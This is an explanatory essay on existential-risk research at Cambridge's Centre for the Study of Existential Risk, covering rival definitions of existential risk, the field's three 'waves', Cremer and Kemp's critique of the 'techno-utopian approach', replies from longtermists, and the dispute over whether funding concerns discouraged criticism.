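# Pluralism, democracy and justice in existential-risk research at Cambridge

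## What is existential-risk research, and where does the Cambridge centre stand in it?

Existential-risk research, or Existential Risk Studies, is the academic study of catastrophes that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers ask what might cause such a catastrophe, how likely it is, why it would be bad and what would prevent it. Their usual subjects are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and artificial intelligence. Scientists have warned about some of these dangers since the 1940s, but researchers began treating them as one class, under one name, little more than two decades ago.

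The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge is one of the best-known institutions in its field. Several researchers there, or close to it, think the field inherited too narrow a set of values from its founders. They want it to draw on a wider range of ethical views and disciplines, answer to the public, and take inequality seriously. The best-known statement of this position is *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford, and Luke Kemp of CSER. Others at the centre disagree. Much of the disagreement depends on a few technical terms, starting with "existential risk" itself.

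### Rival definitions

Most discussions of existential risk start from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, call this perhaps the most canonical definition to date. Bostrom's 2013 version keeps both parts, which Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh paraphrase in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* as premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for future development.

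"Potential" is the contentious word. For Bostrom it means above all the chance to reach technological maturity, the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. On this view, a humanity that lived in comfort for millions of years without reaching it would have suffered an existential catastrophe. In 2002 Bostrom called this outcome a "crunch", as distinct from a "bang", or sudden extinction. He also described "shrieks", in which a posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a small fraction of what it could have, and "whimpers", in which it slowly loses everything of value.

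Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, also emphasized potential in *The Precipice* (2020), which, according to expanding.mind's outline, defines an existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia. In 2015, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt had proposed a more abstract definition, an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". They had in mind a worldwide totalitarian state that oppresses people for a time and then falls, so that humanity can resume its course. Bostrom's definition excludes this case because the damage is not permanent.

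Beard and many colleagues use the term "existential risk" more narrowly, or avoid it and refer to human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* page likewise describes CSER's official remit as risks that could lead to "human extinction or civilisational collapse". The centre does not require a single definition, however, and Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both worked there, adopted Bostrom's wider one.

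A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide loss that humanity might survive. Definitions vary, but one common threshold is the death of about 10% of the world's population, or comparable damage. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat existential risks as the most severe global catastrophic risks, those that would leave no possibility of recovery. Five imagined cases would be classified as follows.

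| Imagined case | Bostrom | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Extinction or collapse only | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilisation collapses and never recovers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People live well for ever, but technology stops advancing | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| A world tyranny lasts for generations, then falls | No | Yes | No | Probably |
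| A pandemic kills a fifth of humanity, which then recovers | No | No | No | Yes |

Almost anyone would call extinction or permanent collapse a disaster, but comfortable stagnation is a disaster only to people who already believe that humanity ought to become more than it is.

### The ideas behind the definitions

Total utilitarians believe that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, counting everyone who will ever live. On this view, twenty billion people with a well-being of 5 each (100 billion in all) are better than ten billion with a well-being of 8 each (80 billion), so bringing happy people into existence is itself good. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who first drew that conclusion, called extinction "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view". Many philosophers disagree, including some utilitarians. Jan Narveson's well-known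 reply was that we should favour making people happy and be neutral about making happy people.

Transhumanists think it is good to explore ways of living beyond current human biological limits, for instance by editing genes to halt ageing. The same techniques could help someone build an unusually dangerous pathogen. This dual use helps explain why people with high hopes for new technology were the first to study its worst dangers systematically.

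Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermists add that it matters more than anything else in the most important choices. A longtermist donor might fund defences against engineered pandemics before malaria nets, even if the nets would save more people this decade, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Nick Beckstead, whose doctoral thesis was the fullest early statement of the position, wrote with Peter Singer and Matt Wage that "the worst thing about human extinction is that there would be no future generations".

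Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its donors have paid for much existential-risk research and may soon have more to give. In *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, nescio13 (2026) reports that William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, expects "a huge unlock of charitable money" after the AI company Anthropic goes public.

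These arguments rely heavily on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) gives the simple example that if mathematicians could lower the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the people now alive.

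The result is very different when the calculation includes future people. Bostrom supposed that 10⁵⁴ years of life might lie ahead, and gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being right. He then considered reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² years of life. Bostrom said that such a reduction would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives (10²⁰ lives), but his figures give a much larger number, since 10³² years is equivalent to 10³⁰ lives of a hundred years each.

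Beard and Torres point out that one can treat the absurd size of the answer as a reason to reject the argument's premises. Effective altruists discuss the same difficulty as "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger claims to be able to create immense happiness or suffering and demands obedience. If the claimed stakes are high enough, even a minute chance that the stranger is honest seems to oblige one to comply.

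Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas brought a different vocabulary into existential-risk research from disaster law and policy at the University of Copenhagen. A hazard is the harmful event, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets it do damage, and exposure is the people and systems in its way. In a volcanic super-eruption, the eruption is the hazard, a food supply that cannot cope with dim sunlight is the vulnerability, and the exposure is the farms and people under the darkened sky. They concluded that a modest shock might end a civilisation that was already fragile enough, a possibility that research on only the largest hazards would miss.

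### The Cambridge centre

The cosmologist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to the centre's *About us* page, and they work on biological, environmental and AI risks and on managing extreme risk. Since November 2023 CSER has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside two centres that work mainly on AI. The historian Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023 and later left for Columbia University. S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from Helsinki who studies nuclear war, succeeded him in March 2025, according to the institute's *Sonja Amadae* page, and remains director in 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* (2024)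 advertisement announced a master's course in Global Risk and Resilience, the first full-time postgraduate course in the field, with an intake planned for October 2025. SJ Beard and the philosopher of science Shahar Avin were on the staff in early 2025, when CSER listed Luke Kemp and Natalie Jones as former research associates who had stayed on as affiliates. Under Amadae, the centre's work includes public participation. She said in the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* in May 2026 that citizens of democracies need to understand nuclear weapons and demand more openness about them. She and her colleagues had just published a free textbook for that purpose.

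### Three waves of research

Beard and Émile P. Torres, a critic of longtermism, wrote the most detailed history of the field from the Cambridge side. They sort the research into three "waves", each a set of shared definitions, values, classifications and methods.

The transhumanist wave began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Earlier authors had mostly written about particular threats. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto was about nuclear weapons, and in the 1980s Carl Sagan warned that soot from burning cities could block out the sun. Bostrom treated all such threats together and asked what the future would lose because of them. In a 2003 paper he estimated how many people might live in that future. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains perhaps 10¹³ stars, and if each could support 10¹⁰ people, then 10²³ people could live there in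 every century. He considered the wars and plagues of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" compared with such numbers. He concluded that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster.

Researchers of this period worked mainly by listing causes. They traced the chain of events from a nuclear exchange to a famine, for example, and looked for a link to break. Beard and Torres think this method works only where a few simple chains lead to disaster. They also think the wave's ethical commitments cut it off from possible allies, because most people do not want to fill the galaxy with posthumans.

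The effective-altruist wave followed from about 2009 and brought in money, recruits and new institutions. Beard and Torres list CSER among the centres that the movement helped to found. Effective altruists had no prior commitment to transhumanism and chose causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable each problem was. On those grounds, many of them put the control of superintelligent AI ahead of climate change, which already had far more people working on it. They also favoured numerical estimates of probability, which they drew from surveys of experts, simple models and sometimes one author's best guess.

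Beard (2023), in *Afterword*, describes this second period as resting on "a far weaker set of assumptions" than the first. The longer history only partly supports this, because in it effective altruists drop transhumanism but still try to maximise the amount of value in the world, usually in utilitarian terms. The second period is also not over. Beard and Torres, whose account stops at 2020, estimated that a large portion of the field's scholars, and maybe a significant majority, were effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

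Beard and Torres place themselves in the systems wave. Its members think existential risk arises from complex systems, with feedback loops and sudden changes, and they give vulnerability and exposure as much attention as hazards. In an early example from 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh combined the study of global catastrophe with research on the limits of the Earth's environment. In 2018 Avin and five colleagues, working at CSER, classified catastrophes by the critical systems they would break (food supply, for example), how the damage would spread around the world, and the failures of prevention that would let it happen. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks such as asteroids and rogue AI, which are sudden and easy to assign to a discipline, to slow and messy ones such as soil erosion. She thinks extinction is bad because it harms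 the people who live through it, not because a vast future is lost.

These researchers share no ethical theory, and several reject maximising future value outright. Justice became prominent a little later. In Beard and Torres's history it appears mainly in the closing pages, where they observe that the field is overwhelmingly white, male and English-speaking, and hope that it will come to champion a fairer global order. By 2023 Beard was listing attention to global injustice among the features that distinguished the new research, and in the same year a public statement called for pluralism in the field.

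This is a history by two participants, who are open about their involvement. They warn that the waves are not schools, that individual scholars have moved between them, and that no wave has replaced another. Some of the sorting is still awkward. They include Bostrom's classification of the ways a new technology might devastate civilisation in the section on the systems wave, then concede that he is still thinking chiefly about hazards.

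Beard calls this way of telling the story "by no means universally shared" and names two alternatives. One is Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020), about the much longer process by which people came to understand that their species could die out. The other is Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk*, though it is not wholly independent, since Beard and Torres thank Kemp for his comments on their draft. Cremer and Kemp group transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism as a single "techno-utopian approach", which they regard as dominant.

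## What is the "techno-utopian approach", and does it describe the field fairly?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) use the name "techno-utopian approach" for the ethical assumptions behind the field's founding texts. They argue that few people share these assumptions, and they think the assumptions are hidden in the field's definitions and its tools for assessing risk. They also consider how the study of catastrophe could backfire, for instance by lending support to drastic countermeasures, and propose ways to make the field more varied and democratic. Much of their case depends on how well the name fits the people and texts they apply it to.

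### Three pillars and three claims

Cremer and Kemp build the approach on three "pillars of belief": transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They spell out what the combination amounts to in three linked claims:

1. A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value, particularly in the lives of posthuman beings.
2. To fall short of that value, or to lose the capacity to reach it, would be an existential catastrophe.
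3. Humanity has an overwhelming duty to prevent such a catastrophe, if necessary by exceptional measures.

Total utilitarianism holds that every additional happy life adds value. Transhumanism raises the possible total, since enhanced or digital beings might be both happier and far more numerous than we are. Cremer and Kemp cite Jason Matheney's estimate of at least 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth, and Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ simulated people per century if our descendants turn the matter of the local supercluster into computers. Strong longtermism holds that the value of these possible future lives should guide what we do now.

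A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others. A transhumanist may care only about letting living people enhance themselves, and a total utilitarian may think the distant future too unpredictable to influence. A longtermist may hope only that ordinary human generations continue on Earth for a long time. Cremer and Kemp still think the three beliefs reinforce one another, because the usual calculations for strong longtermism assume continued technological development, happy descendants and settlements in space.

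Cremer and Kemp call the techno-utopian approach an "ideal type", a sociological term for a simplified model of the essential features of something that varies in practice. They compare it to capitalism, a label that fits both Sweden and the United States although their economies are very different. Similarly, they expect authors to share the approach's broad vision, but not to accept every element of it.

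This is a reasonable way to describe a tradition, and it protects them from the objection that a particular author rejects one of the elements. It also makes their larger claims harder to test. They say the most widely read publications contain "a significant number" of the elements, but not how many are enough. Readers might disagree about whether a book that accepts only longtermism is techno-utopian.

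### When a good society counts as a catastrophe

The clearest statement of the approach is Bostrom's 2013 classification of existential catastrophes into four kinds, according to their relation to technological maturity.

| Kind of catastrophe | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | An engineered pandemic kills everyone |
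| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, collapses repeatedly or levels off | People keep today's technology for ever |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is irredeemably bad | A dictatorship takes control of the mature technology and never loses it |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then wrecks them | A mature civilisation destroys itself in a war |

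Cremer and Kemp ask readers to imagine humanity living sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. This society would count as a case of permanent stagnation because it levels off before reaching technological maturity.

Bostrom's definition has this result because it compares the society with a far larger possible future. Suppose that ten billion people live in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the society contains 10¹⁰ × 10⁷ = 10¹⁷ lives. Bostrom's estimate for the supercluster is 10³⁸ lives in a single century. The whole billion years would therefore hold about 10⁻²¹ of the lives that one century of the technologically mature future could hold. Measured against that future, the loss is permanent and drastic, which is all the definition requires.

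Cremer and Kemp object that the approach equates this society with extinction in a nuclear war. That is a slight overstatement, because two events can both be existential catastrophes without being equally bad, and a total utilitarian would much prefer 10¹⁷ happy lives to an empty planet. But that difference is tiny compared with what is supposedly lost in both cases. Anyone who took Bostrom's figures at face value would have almost as much reason to prevent the pleasant plateau as the war, and few people would accept that.

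It is also unclear what "permanent" means. Bostrom wrote that the "permanent foreclosure of any possibility" of transforming human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. A society that could resume technological progress at any time, but decided against it in every generation, would not have foreclosed any possibility. Yet it would never reach technological maturity, and his classification makes no exception for stagnation by choice. Much of the later argument between critics and longtermists concerns the difference between losing an option and declining to use it.

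### Does the approach dominate the field?

Cremer and Kemp offer three kinds of evidence that the term describes the field fairly. First, they compare citations on Google Scholar in May 2021, when Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 between them and the 2018 paper in which Liu, Lauta and Maas brought hazard, vulnerability and exposure into the field had 24. Second, they list the popular books through which most outsiders meet the subject: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which was not yet published. Third, they point to sympathetic funders, in particular Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose essays on "the most important century" they think strongly echo the approach.

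Cremer and Kemp themselves call the citation comparison imperfect. Its main problem is that the papers differ in age. Bostrom's had been available for nineteen and eight years, and the rival paper for about three. Bostrom's papers received roughly 39 citations each per year against the rival's 8, a lead of about five to one instead of more than forty to one. Authors also cite definitions to criticise them, as Cremer and Kemp do. The figures show that nearly everyone who enters the field starts from Bostrom's vocabulary, but not how many people share his hopes for the future.

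The list of books has a similar limit. *The Precipice* is clearly longtermist, and its last chapter discusses space settlement and human enhancement at length, but Ord defines existential risk without mentioning technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp reply that he is neutral only in the abstract, because the future he describes most enthusiastically is the techno-utopian one. The criticism is fair, but a writer can describe one future as attractive without calling every other future a catastrophe.

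When Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished *Democratising Risk* as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, they added a list of highlights. The first is that the techno-utopian approach "currently" dominates the field. The citation counts given in support still date from May 2021, so they are weak evidence for a claim about the present. Some of the rival work that Beard and Torres describe as the systems wave appeared between then and the republication.

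Direct evidence about what researchers believe is scarce. Beard and Torres's estimate that longtermist effective altruists made up much of the field supports Cremer and Kemp on longtermism, but not on transhumanism. Matt Boyd, who studies catastrophic risk in New Zealand, wrote to Cremer and Kemp that it had been "a bit of a surprise" to see the approach described as the field's paradigm. Boyd had come to the study of extinction through hospital safety and public health, and in five or six years in the field had never felt drawn to strong longtermism, transhumanism or technological progress. Boyd welcomed most of their recommendations, which makes the testimony more credible, but it is the experience of one person working far from Oxford.

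A survey asking researchers which of the three claims they accept would settle the question better than citations or anecdotes. Neither Cremer and Kemp nor their critics offer one. Until someone does, it is safer to call the approach "historically dominant", as Cremer and Kemp do in their introduction, than currently dominant.

### Do few people share its values?

Cremer and Kemp say that the approach is "likely a rare view among the global population", but add that this would not make it false. They worry that a field which relies on one unusual view, when nobody can be sure which moral view is right, will misjudge which risks matter and to whom.

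For transhumanism, Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, which drew 760 responses. About 90% of the respondents were men, and their median age was between 30 and 33. The survey is now nearly twenty years old, and it covered only people who had joined the association, so it doesn't show how many others would welcome a longer life or a better memory. Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows how many people would accept some of the movement's premises.

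For utilitarianism, Cremer and Kemp report that 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that judge acts by their results. Only some consequentialists are utilitarians, and only some of those aim to maximise total wellbeing. The figure comes from the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers questioned 931 philosophers. In the same survey, 25.9% favoured deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, 18.2% favoured virtue ethics, and the rest chose something else. The 2020 survey let people endorse more than one answer, and about 31% chose consequentialism, 32% deontology and 37% virtue ethics. No theory comes close to a majority in either survey. If 23.6% makes utilitarianism unrepresentative, the same standard would rule out building a field on any single ethical theory. Cremer and Kemp might well accept this, since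 they want the field to use several.

Experiments on ordinary people are more informative. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published a study with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers also asked which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. A longtermist will say the one between the last two, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. Fewer than a quarter of the participants agreed. Most thought the difference between no catastrophe and the death of 80% was greater, apparently because they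 were thinking of the immediate deaths.

More people found extinction uniquely bad when Schubert and his colleagues described it as the result of universal sterilisation, which kills nobody, or reminded them to consider the long-term consequences. About three-quarters found it uniquely bad when told that the survivors would go on to build a far better world. People committed to reducing existential risk mostly gave this longtermist answer without prompting, which is good evidence that they differ from the public in at least this respect.

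Caviola and three colleagues later studied attitudes to population size in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, people considered it good to create a new happy person, which Narveson thought neutral, and bad to create an unhappy one. Unlike total utilitarians, they gave suffering more weight than happiness and cared about the average level of well-being as well as the total. When encouraged to reflect before answering, they gave more weight to the total. In further studies in the United States and China, Matthew Coleman, Caviola and others found that people wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but would make it the top priority only if the chance of extinction were around 30%. The median American put that chance at 5% for this century.

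Cremer and Kemp cite the earlier of these experiments and accurately say that the support they found depended on context and framing. That is a weaker conclusion than "fringe position", their phrase for the whole approach. The public appears to hold something like a milder version of the longtermist's concern, in which a good future matters but the deaths of living people matter more. None of these experiments covered technological stagnation. On that point Cremer and Kemp have to rely on how their readers are likely to react to the billion-year society, and I know of no reason to think they have misjudged that reaction.

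### Torres's critique and the longtermist replies

Émile P. Torres had attacked similar ideas earlier in 2021 in a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, and did so again that year in essays for the magazines *Aeon* and *Current Affairs*. Torres went further than Cremer and Kemp, arguing in the *Aeon* essay that when longtermists speak of humanity's potential they mean transhumanism, expansion into space and something close to total utilitarianism. Torres believed that an ideology built on these could excuse indifference to poverty and climate change, and even atrocities, for the sake of a glorious future.

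Haydn Belfield, who worked at CSER, replied to the book in March 2021, nine months before Cremer and Kemp published. Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argued that later longtermists, among them Ord, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, had rebuilt the position without his more unusual assumptions. Belfield argued that it doesn't need simulated people, because trillions of human beings will live if our species lasts as long as a typical mammal. It doesn't depend on tiny probabilities either, because Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thought that good policies, such as strong arms control, might cut it by between 1 and 10%. It also doesn't require anyone to favour a posthuman future, because Ord wants humanity to decide that in a later "Long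 Reflection", and staying human and on Earth would be one legitimate use of humanity's potential.

Belfield's last point deals with the case of the billion-year plateau, provided that people choose it freely. His claim that longtermism does not need total utilitarianism is less secure. He relied on Ord's arguments that people can care about existential risk out of obligation to the past, or because a wise civilisation would not gamble with its survival. Cremer and Kemp reply that such reasons explain why many moral theories condemn extinction, but not why the far future should outweigh the present. They are right about strong longtermism, since a duty to one's ancestors does not grow with the number of possible descendants. Their reply has little force against the modest view that the long-run future is one key moral priority.

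Avital Balwit, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, answered the magazine essays in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*. Among other corrections, she pointed out that Torres had quoted Bostrom's statement that reducing existential risk should be priority number "one, two, three and four" without its opening words, which limit it to standard utilitarians. Balwit, who is not a utilitarian, said that Bostrom is not even a consequentialist. She also said that transhumanism was, in her experience, a fringe view among longtermists, and that they agree far more about what to avoid than about what to build.

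Torres answered that the target was the position in Bostrom's papers, whatever he privately believed, and that Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism also rests mostly on utilitarian reasoning. A philosopher may explore the consequences of a theory without accepting it, and critics should say so when they quote him. But readers, donors and officials see the argument, not the author's private reservations, and the argument can influence them.

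Torres and Balwit disagree about philosophy as well as quotations. Torres accepts that we should care about the people who will in fact exist, for example by not leaving them our nuclear waste, but denies that we have any comparable reason to bring as many happy people as possible into existence. Balwit asks us to imagine that everyone on Earth learns that they are sterile. Many would grieve, and she thinks there would be a further loss because nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. The experiments give each of them some support. Participants thought it good to create happy people, but most did not regard the end of all future generations as the worst part of a catastrophe.

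The most bitter exchange was about race. Beckstead's doctoral thesis had suggested that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country might matter more than saving one in a poor country, because the person saved would probably have more influence on later generations. Torres presented the passage as support for white supremacy, in the academic sense of a system that preserves white people's inherited advantages. Balwit replied that Beckstead considered the lives equally valuable in themselves, and that other things are not equal because donations achieve more in poor countries. She also noted that he had given money to fight global poverty while living on a graduate student's income. Belfield added that future generations are a powerless group with no vote.

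These replies defend Beckstead and longtermists' conduct well, but they don't change the structure of the argument. Anyone who values people partly for their influence on the far future has a reason to favour those who already have influence, and must hope that other considerations outweigh it. In a comment under Belfield's reply, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a co-director of CSER, strongly objected to Torres's language and accusations. But he accepted that a field which began in elite British universities and the San Francisco Bay Area might have inherited biases from its founders, and said it should not stay that way.

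### Different values, similar priorities

Many longtermists doubt that the choice of values matters as much as Cremer and Kemp think, because people with quite different moral views have reason to support the same work. One reader of *Democratising Risk* imagined someone who has no interest in transhumanism, wants eight billion unmodified people to keep living on Earth for 100,000 years, and values future generations at 1% of the present one. If each life lasts a century, that future contains 8 trillion lives, which at 1% count as much as 80 billion present lives. That is still ten times the present population, so preventing extinction remains extremely important.

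Boyd makes a case for reducing the risk of global catastrophe that doesn't rely on the interests of future generations. The worst thing that could happen to the people now alive is for all of them to die, and health economists already know how to compare the cost of a measure with the years of healthy life it saves. Boyd argues that when this calculation includes the probability of a global catastrophe, reducing the risk looks worthwhile for the present generation alone. Boyd also thinks this argument works better on ministers, who tend to find longtermism esoteric.

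Disagreements about priorities often have little to do with values, so even a field made up entirely of techno-utopians could have them. Belfield defends longtermism but disputes Ord's ranking of climate change, nuclear weapons and the collapse of civilisation. Balwit says longtermists differ over climate change because they disagree about whether it could cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse.

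The convergence is real but narrower than the replies suggest. It is strongest on extinction and on measures that require little sacrifice from the living, such as better surveillance of new diseases. It weakens as the sacrifice grows, because somebody who counts the future as ten times the present will accept some hardship today to protect it, while somebody who counts it as 10³⁸ lives per century has no obvious limit on how much to accept. There is no convergence on the plateau, which Boyd's calculation gives no reason to fear and Bostrom's gives almost as much reason to fear as a nuclear war.

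Cremer and Kemp's description therefore fits the field's inherited definitions much better than it fits the researchers who use them. This is a weaker criticism than theirs, but still a serious one, because people who adopt a definition can adopt its assumptions without noticing. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction, although it also covers permanent collapse and dystopia. Boyd, who has worked on these risks for years and does not share the techno-utopian vision, admitted making the same mistake.

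## Did fear of losing funding discourage criticism?

When Cremer and Kemp released *Democratising Risk* in December 2021, Cremer announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in a post about how hard it had been to publish. The post drew more than three hundred comments. Some readers argued about utopias and definitions, but many argued about whether researchers who depend on a few rich donors can safely criticise ideas that those donors like.

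### Twenty-eight versions

The pair released the twenty-eighth version. More than 20 people had reviewed the drafts, including about ten whom the pair had sought out as likely sceptics. Cremer praised many reviewers for judging the arguments on their merits and improving them. Others, she wrote, accused the pair of poor scholarship and bad intentions. Some told them that the field already welcomed criticism, and that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or did not dominate.

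According to Cremer, these last reviewers tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend funders sympathetic to the approach. The reviewers, many of them senior scholars, told Cremer and Kemp privately that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism might lose grants from the movement's donors, such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and had considered publishing it anonymously. Some effective altruists told them that they agreed with the arguments but did not want to be named.

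The pair wrote of the feared loss of grants, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." Cremer objected to a system in which a few wealthy donors and their advisers could steer a whole field. But she specifically accused scholars who worried about funders, and did not say that any funder had threatened anyone. Several replies did not mention this distinction.

She also thought that reviewers had applied a double standard, demanding very strong evidence for the paper's arguments for democracy when the field had adopted other ideas with almost no peer-reviewed research behind them. Her examples were the test of importance, neglectedness and tractability, and "differential technological development", the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The complaint has some force, although anyone who criticises a whole field should expect harder questions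 than someone who offers it a rule of thumb. Her remark that a reviewer's identification with effective altruism best predicted a hostile reaction is weaker evidence, because it is an impression from a small group of reviewers that the pair had picked themselves.

### Who paid for the field

Cremer and Kemp gave their figures on funding in a footnote to the paper.

| Source of money | Recipient or purpose | Amount |
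|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Start of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit | $10 million |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, with others | The same institute's programme on AI safety | $25 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Over $14 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Start of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Washington | $55 million |
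| Open Philanthropy | All grants on global catastrophic risks | Over $37 million |
| Open Philanthropy | All grants on biosecurity and pandemics | $99 million |
| Open Philanthropy | All grants on potential risks from AI | $196 million |

The last three rows are running totals up to 1 December 2021. They add up to $332 million, about 59% of it for AI, and probably include some of the individual grants listed above them. Open Philanthropy's money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Musk also sat on CSER's advisory board.

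Cremer and Kemp offered the list only as an indication of where the field's resources came from. It leaves out universities and governments, so readers cannot calculate what share of the field's income came from the donors it names. Some of the AI grants had little to do with existential risk. The list also omits what may have been the largest gift. *Politico* reported in 2024 that Buterin had given the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth more than $660 million in 2021. The footnote does show that a few fortunes from the technology industry paid for much of the work, but it cannot show that the donors used their position to discourage anyone.

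Cremer's employer, the Future of Humanity Institute, had a good deal of Open Philanthropy funding to lose. Aaron Gertler, who had run the Forum and was about to join Open Philanthropy, searched its grants database and found no grants to CSER. Kemp's colleagues at CSER, in Cambridge, therefore had no such grant to protect, though they might have hoped for one or worried about younger researchers who would need to apply for jobs elsewhere.

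### The funders' replies

William MacAskill replied while on holiday, having only skimmed the paper. He said he was sorry that people had discouraged the pair, and he offered to fund "red team" work (a deliberate search for weaknesses) on effective altruism, longtermism or their practical consequences. He gave an email address for suggestions and promised to consider them by the end of January.

Nick Beckstead wrote that such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" in any funding decision he made. His reply mattered because he had been a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy for years and had just become chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the charity attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was also one of the longtermists under attack, since Torres had made notorious the passage in Beckstead's thesis about lives in rich and poor countries. Another commenter was glad that the pair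 had published, and said that whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which distributes smaller donors' money, said it wanted to fund criticism of the movement's popular ideas. That commenter was almost certainly Jonas Vollmer, who lists the post among his former jobs.

Promises like these have some value, because they were public and a rejected critic could quote them. One reader who recommends grants said that criticism of orthodox views was a strong point in an applicant's favour "so long as it's well argued". But a grant-maker who dislikes a conclusion may sincerely find the argument for it bad.

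Gertler thought it inconceivable that Open Philanthropy would stop funding the Future of Humanity Institute over one paper. He reasoned that the funder had supported dozens of organisations working on AI, with perhaps hundreds of scholars, some of whom must have written things it disagreed with. He had looked for proof of retaliation for years and found none. He observed that the one concrete case of suppression in Torres's article about censorship in the movement was a Facebook post that a moderator deleted in 2013 and later regretted deleting. He was angry that, by Cremer's account, reviewers had accused the pair of bad intentions.

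Cremer largely agreed with him and had also seen too little evidence to justify the senior scholars' reaction. She had asked them for some and found their answers unconvincing, and her own experience with people at Open Philanthropy "in fact suggests the opposite". But she argued that people with influence over junior researchers' posts had believed in the danger to funding and acted on it. Open Philanthropy might be behaving perfectly well, she wrote, while researchers lower down behaved as if it would not.

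The funders had therefore denied something that Cremer never alleged. The claims that people tried to stop publication and that the pair lost collaborators rest on her word and Kemp's. They named nobody, to protect people's privacy, and published no correspondence. "Tried to prevent" could describe anything from friendly advice to a threat against somebody's job, and commenters who asked which it was got no clear answer. One commenter suggested that the reviewers liked the pair and were worried about their livelihoods. That fits most of Cremer's account but does not explain the accusations of bad faith.

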